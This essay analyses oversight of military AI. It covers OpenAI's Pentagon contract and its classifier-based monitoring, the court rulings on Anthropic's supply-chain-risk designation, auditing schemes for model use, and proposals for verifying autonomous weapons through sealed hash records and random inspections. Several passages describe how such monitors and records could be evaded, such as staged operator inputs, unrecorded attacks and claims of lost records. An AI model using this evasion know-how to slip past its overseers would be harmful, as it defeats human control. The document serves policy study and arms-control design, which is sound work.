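OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic, and it claims to have the access that Anthropic lacked. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses, and keeps cleared staff "in the loop". OpenAI expects this to let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which cover mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

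This is the company's account of its own contract. Amodei, a competitor, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information claims to have published. Whether the arrangement works probably depends on the kind of breach. A classifier may well detect a request to compile files on thousands of Americans. But "list the vehicles in this picture" is the same request whether the answer goes to a traffic survey or an artillery battery. Cleared staff could try to find out which, but a clearance doesn't entitle them to know about every operation, and they couldn't publish what they learned.

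OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the agreement excludes. That exclusion rules out a drone that keeps searching for targets after losing its link, but not software in a data centre that picks targets and sends the coordinates to a weapon. CSIS thinks the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover such software. The published contract language forbids using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the strength of that limit depends on those rules.

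Ending the contract is a poor remedy for a breach because it doesn't establish what happened and can make the next audit harder. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn's worry that automation bias may rise temporarily after a change of model, because people will still be checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

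### What the courts decided

In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation and found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that whether this law applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

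By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, but the court had apparently not ruled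 on the request by early December. Meanwhile, the department may continue removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

Neither ruling gives suppliers a right to see how the military uses their products. The appeals court's reading may discourage suppliers from building in safeguards, because the court counted restrictions trained into Claude as grounds for the designation. A supplier whose filters can refuse a request, as OpenAI's might, could face the same argument.

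A cleared inspector who works for neither the supplier nor the units using the model could do the checking instead. Claude Gov's risk scores already exist inside the classified network. The inspector could examine the highest-scoring prompts and 300 random ones, find out what each was used for, and tell the supplier only how many broke the terms. If none of the random prompts did, the rate of breaches is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 10,000 breaches in a million prompts. The supplier would learn nothing secret and would have no say in any operation. The contract would have to define "mass surveillance" precisely enough for an inspector to recognise it, but the official who spoke to Axios complained of considerable grey areas around both prohibited uses.

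### Whether to ban what nobody can audit

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. Its reasons are mainly legal and ethical, but the limits on auditing also support a ban. When a swarm of one-way drones hunts fighters behind a jammed front line, the records burn with the drones, investigators can't visit the strike sites, and the pictures may not show whether a person was a fighter. If investigators could check one strike in ten and found 5% of those wrong, the error rate across all strikes could be anywhere from 0.5% to 90.5%, so the army couldn't claim on that evidence to control the weapon.

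Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the alternative is human soldiers, who often leave worse records. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could monitor conduct on the battlefield and report violations that soldiers keep quiet about. Riflemen carry no log, so two soldiers who shoot a farmer by mistake can agree on a story. The crew of the *Vincennes* honestly remembered the aircraft descending, but the tapes showed that it wasn't. A machine with a camera and a tamper-evident log would at least give investigators a record to compare with such accounts.

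This is a fair point about machines that keep their records and return with them, but the swarm does not. Soldiers also have some advantages as sources of evidence, because investigators can question them separately and one occasionally reports his comrades. A soldier's bad judgement also doesn't spread to a thousand others overnight, as a faulty update can among machines.

Taken strictly, though, the argument for a ban would also rule out artillery. Suppose 5% of the vehicle tool's checked flags are wrong. To show that the overall error rate is below 8% without assuming anything about the unchecked flags, an auditor would have to check about 97% of all flags. No army could check that share of its artillery strikes either, and hardly anyone wants to ban artillery for that reason. It matters more whether any other control remains when auditing fails. An officer chose the artillery's target,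 and investigators can ask him why. An analyst looks at each of the vehicle tool's flags, and the ministry can keep the tool out of the orchards.

The swarm leaves an auditor almost nothing to examine except the time and area that someone set before launch. If there may be civilians in that area, the case for banning it is strong, even if other systems keep good records. The case is much weaker for a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles over open sea, because the ship normally keeps its radar recordings and the targets are not people. For weapons in between, a ministry could forbid any launch without a working recorder and a second drone to film the result. Commanders under attack will want exceptions, and the ministry should record who granted each one.

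## Proving compliance to other states

Suppose two rival states agree that a person must choose every target. Each will suspect the other of secretly letting machines choose, because a weapon that doesn't wait for an operator can fire first. A report from a defence ministry's own inspector won't reassure the other state, and neither state will let the other read its software or watch its operations. Each therefore has to prove its compliance without revealing how it fights.

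### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Arms inspectors have mostly counted and measured objects. A missile needs a launcher, and enriching uranium takes rows of centrifuges that are hard to hide. An autonomous weapon, however, may look exactly like one that a person operates. If an engineer connected the vehicle tool to an armed drone, a single setting might determine whether the drone fired only after an analyst accepted a flag or whenever the confidence score passed 0.60.

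An inspector who read a weapon's code might learn whether it can attack autonomously. But Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, observes that armed forces would consider such an inspection much too intrusive, and that a state could quickly upload a version with autonomous attack afterwards. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, notes that even well-documented software is hard to interpret, and that a state may obscure its code on purpose.

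A drone's hardware gives a few clues about whether it chooses its own targets. A drone without a radio link presumably does, but one with a link may do so too. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. But Altmann counts around 40 countries that already have armed drones and doesn't expect these countries to give them up soon.

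### Checking afterwards who gave the order

Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton, and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann had already proposed a way round this. Inspectors would stop trying to establish what a weapon can do and would check, after an attack, whether a person had ordered it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, describe a treaty that makes a named operator and commander answerable for every attack by a remotely operated weapon. It would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells. The scheme works as follows:

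1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", so called because its design is open to everyone, computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the command to fire.
3. The station sends this identifier to another glass box on the weapon, which has noted for itself when the weapon fired.
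4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit from time to time, collect the stored data and check that the boxes work.
5. If someone questions an attack, the organisation asks for the record and recomputes the hash. If it matches the one on file, nobody has altered the record since the box sealed it.

As with hash-chained logs, the hashes reveal nothing about the fighting. In Altmann's later version, the state opens a record only when it no longer matters to the conflict, perhaps months after the attack. A one-way drone would send its data to the control station before impact, and the station would store both hashes.

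Here are three invented attacks as the inspectors might see them:

| Command to fire | Weapon fired | Identifier on the weapon | What the inspectors can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:13 | 09:14:16 | Present | A command preceded the shot |
| 09:20:05 | 09:20:02 | Present | The recorded command did not cause the shot |
| None | 09:31:40 | Absent | Nobody ordered it from a sealed station, or the equipment failed |

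The second conclusion depends on accurate clocks. If the two clocks could differ by five seconds, a gap of three seconds would settle nothing.

### What a matching record proves

A matching record makes it hard for a state to invent a human decision months after a machine has attacked. But it doesn't show that the person exercised any judgement, since even analyst A-17's click after 4.4 seconds would leave a flawless record. Gubrud and Altmann set a stricter standard: commanders must hold fire unless they can tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's target recognition. Inspectors could see from the video whether A-17 had opened the full-resolution picture, but rival states would seldom agree on whether that was enough.

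A record can also be false from the start. A state could film an operator pressing a button that does nothing, while software issues the real commands. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that the evidence would be difficult to forge. In 2024 Altmann was still calling for a systematic study of how states could cheat.

The largest gap is that some attacks may never enter the records. An unregistered drone, or one without a glass box, leaves no hash to check. Even complete and accurate records cover only past attacks, so a drone that complied in all of them could start choosing its own targets after its next update.

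### Opening records at random

Under the 2013 proposal, inspectors would ask for a record only if they had evidence of a violation. Gubrud later suggested adding a quota of random inspections, which can catch violations that nobody suspected. Altmann includes both random selection and challenges.

Suppose a state has deposited hashes for 500 engagements, 10 of which broke the rule, and inspectors open 50 records at random. The chance that they miss all ten is:

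(450 ÷ 500) × (449 ÷ 499) × … × (441 ÷ 491) ≈ 0.35

The first fraction is the chance that one particular violation is among the 450 unopened records. Each later fraction is the chance that another violation is also unopened, given that the earlier ones are. The inspectors therefore have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten violations.

| Records opened, out of 500 | Chance of finding any of 10 violations | Chance of finding a single violation |
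|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 20% |
| 130 | 95% | 26% |
| 250 | 99.9% | 50% |

A state that broke the rule this often in four successive quarters, with 500 engagements in each, would escape detection in all four inspections only about 1.4% of the time. A state that broke it only once, in its most important battle, would probably escape detection. Random inspection is therefore good at detecting repeated violations, but a single suspicious attack calls for a challenge inspection. Even if inspectors open 50 of a quarter's 500 records and find no violations, there could still be as many as 27 among the 500, at 95% confidence.

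These figures hold only if the state recorded every engagement and can't influence which records the inspectors see. If the ten violations never produced a hash, the inspectors could open all 500 records and find nothing. A state could also influence what they see by making excuses. Records do burn in combat, so inspectors might agree to overlook one missing record in each draw of 50. A guilty state would then falsely claim to have lost the most incriminating record, and the inspectors would catch it only if they had drawn at least two violations. That cuts the probability of catching it from 65% to 26%. A missing record should count against the state unless other evidence, such as a wreck, explains the loss.

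The draw needs protection from the inspectors as well as the state, since inspectors might want to pick the records that reveal most about tactics. One solution is for the state to choose a long secret number and hand over its hash. The inspectors then announce a number of their own, the state reveals its number, and a published formula turns the two into a list of 50 records. Neither side can steer the result, because each must fix its number before learning the other's. If the state refuses to reveal its number, the treaty should treat that as a failed inspection.

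### Evidence from outside the records

To find attacks that a state never recorded, inspectors need evidence that the state doesn't control. If satellites and witnesses establish 520 drone strikes and the state has deposited only 500 hashes, it has to explain the other 20. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for drones that react faster than a person could, or for hundreds that respond to events together when nobody could be steering them all. Investigators can also take captured drones apart. A drone that can't receive commands probably acted on its own, while one without a specialised AI chip probably couldn't have.

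These signs help inspectors decide which attacks to challenge, but few would prove a violation by themselves. Drones on pre-programmed routes can imitate a swarm, and Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. An enemy who captures a drone could also alter its software before handing it over.

Gubrud argued that sealed records, together with inspections and intelligence, would make a violation too risky to be worthwhile. That seems optimistic for a war with heavy jamming. A drone that loses its link might still satisfy the rule if it follows a target its operator has already picked, but not if it looks for a new one. An army that kept to the rule would have to give up attacks on new targets after losing the link, which a cheating enemy could still carry out.

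### Which methods exist

Altmann says that widely used software can do the hashing and the readout. The equipment that would apply this software to weapons is much less advanced.

| Method | Use in an inspection | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and digital signatures | Show that nobody altered a record, and whose key signed it | In everyday use |
| Joint random draw | Stops either side from steering the choice of records | Established method, not yet part of any weapons treaty |
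| Glass boxes | Link each shot to an earlier command | Proposal; in 2024 Altmann said they still needed development and testing |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prove one fact about a record without revealing the rest | In use for some digital payments, a proposal for weapon records |
| Chips that certify which software they run | Show which version was running | On sale, but a state that owns the chip could tamper with it in a laboratory |

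A state might use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a command preceded a shot, without releasing the video. The proof would not help anyone judge whether the operator had looked properly, because someone would have to watch the video to judge that.

Recent work on verifying AI agreements mostly concerns the large models that companies train and run in data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six layers of verification. It says researchers still know little about how to combine methods without creating new weaknesses. This work is hard to apply to the vehicle tool, because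 a 500 MB model runs on a laptop and there is no data centre to inspect.

### What the UN talks have proposed

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the talks' expert group as of that December, states should review a weapon's legality before using it, much as Article 36 already requires of many of them. They should review it again after changes that significantly affect how it selects or engages targets. They must also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. The draft does not require states to record engagements, and it gives outsiders no right to see such records. It only encourages states to share their legal review practices, as far as secrecy allows.

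The final report of September 2026 is weaker in some respects. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. It kept the principle that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

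The December draft would also let a machine engage targets without a person choosing each one, within limits on area, duration, types of target and number of engagements. Comparing the time of a command with the time of a shot would then test the wrong rule. Inspectors could instead have the state seal the mission order before launch, and later compare its limits, such as three shots within two hours in a given valley, with what the weapon did.

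Some limits are easier to check than others. In a paper for the talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". An inspector can often recognise such an objective, for example a tank, on video, but would need much more evidence to show that soldiers were using a house.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

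Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries support binding rules and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Because the convention works by consensus, a single party can block a decision. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* says that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, and both have argued that existing law is sufficient. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

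This dispute is about whether the rules should be binding. A government may want a treaty without agreeing to admit inspectors. Altmann noted in 2024 that verification had played little part in the debate. He also warned that opponents of arms control have sometimes used the claim that compliance can't be verified as a pretext.

In a national review, a state's own lawyers and testers can see secret files that no foreigner will, but the review gives a rival no reason to believe the result. *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), by a research group called the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), gives policy makers a short overview of the options without proposing a full system. In a statement to the UN talks, iPRAW stressed the concept of human control rather than definitions of autonomy or automation. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme likewise checks whether a person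 gave the order, not what the weapon can do.

A binding rule could be worth having even without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers, which has no compliance measures. This is only partly reassuring, since armies have much more to gain from autonomous weapons than from blinding lasers.

States that distrust each other could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests that they deposit hashes of their attack records with a trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a record is authentic. If a rival accused a state of letting a machine choose a target, the state could open the record of that attack. This would help an honest state defend itself, but because states could keep their other records closed, it would do little to expose violations.
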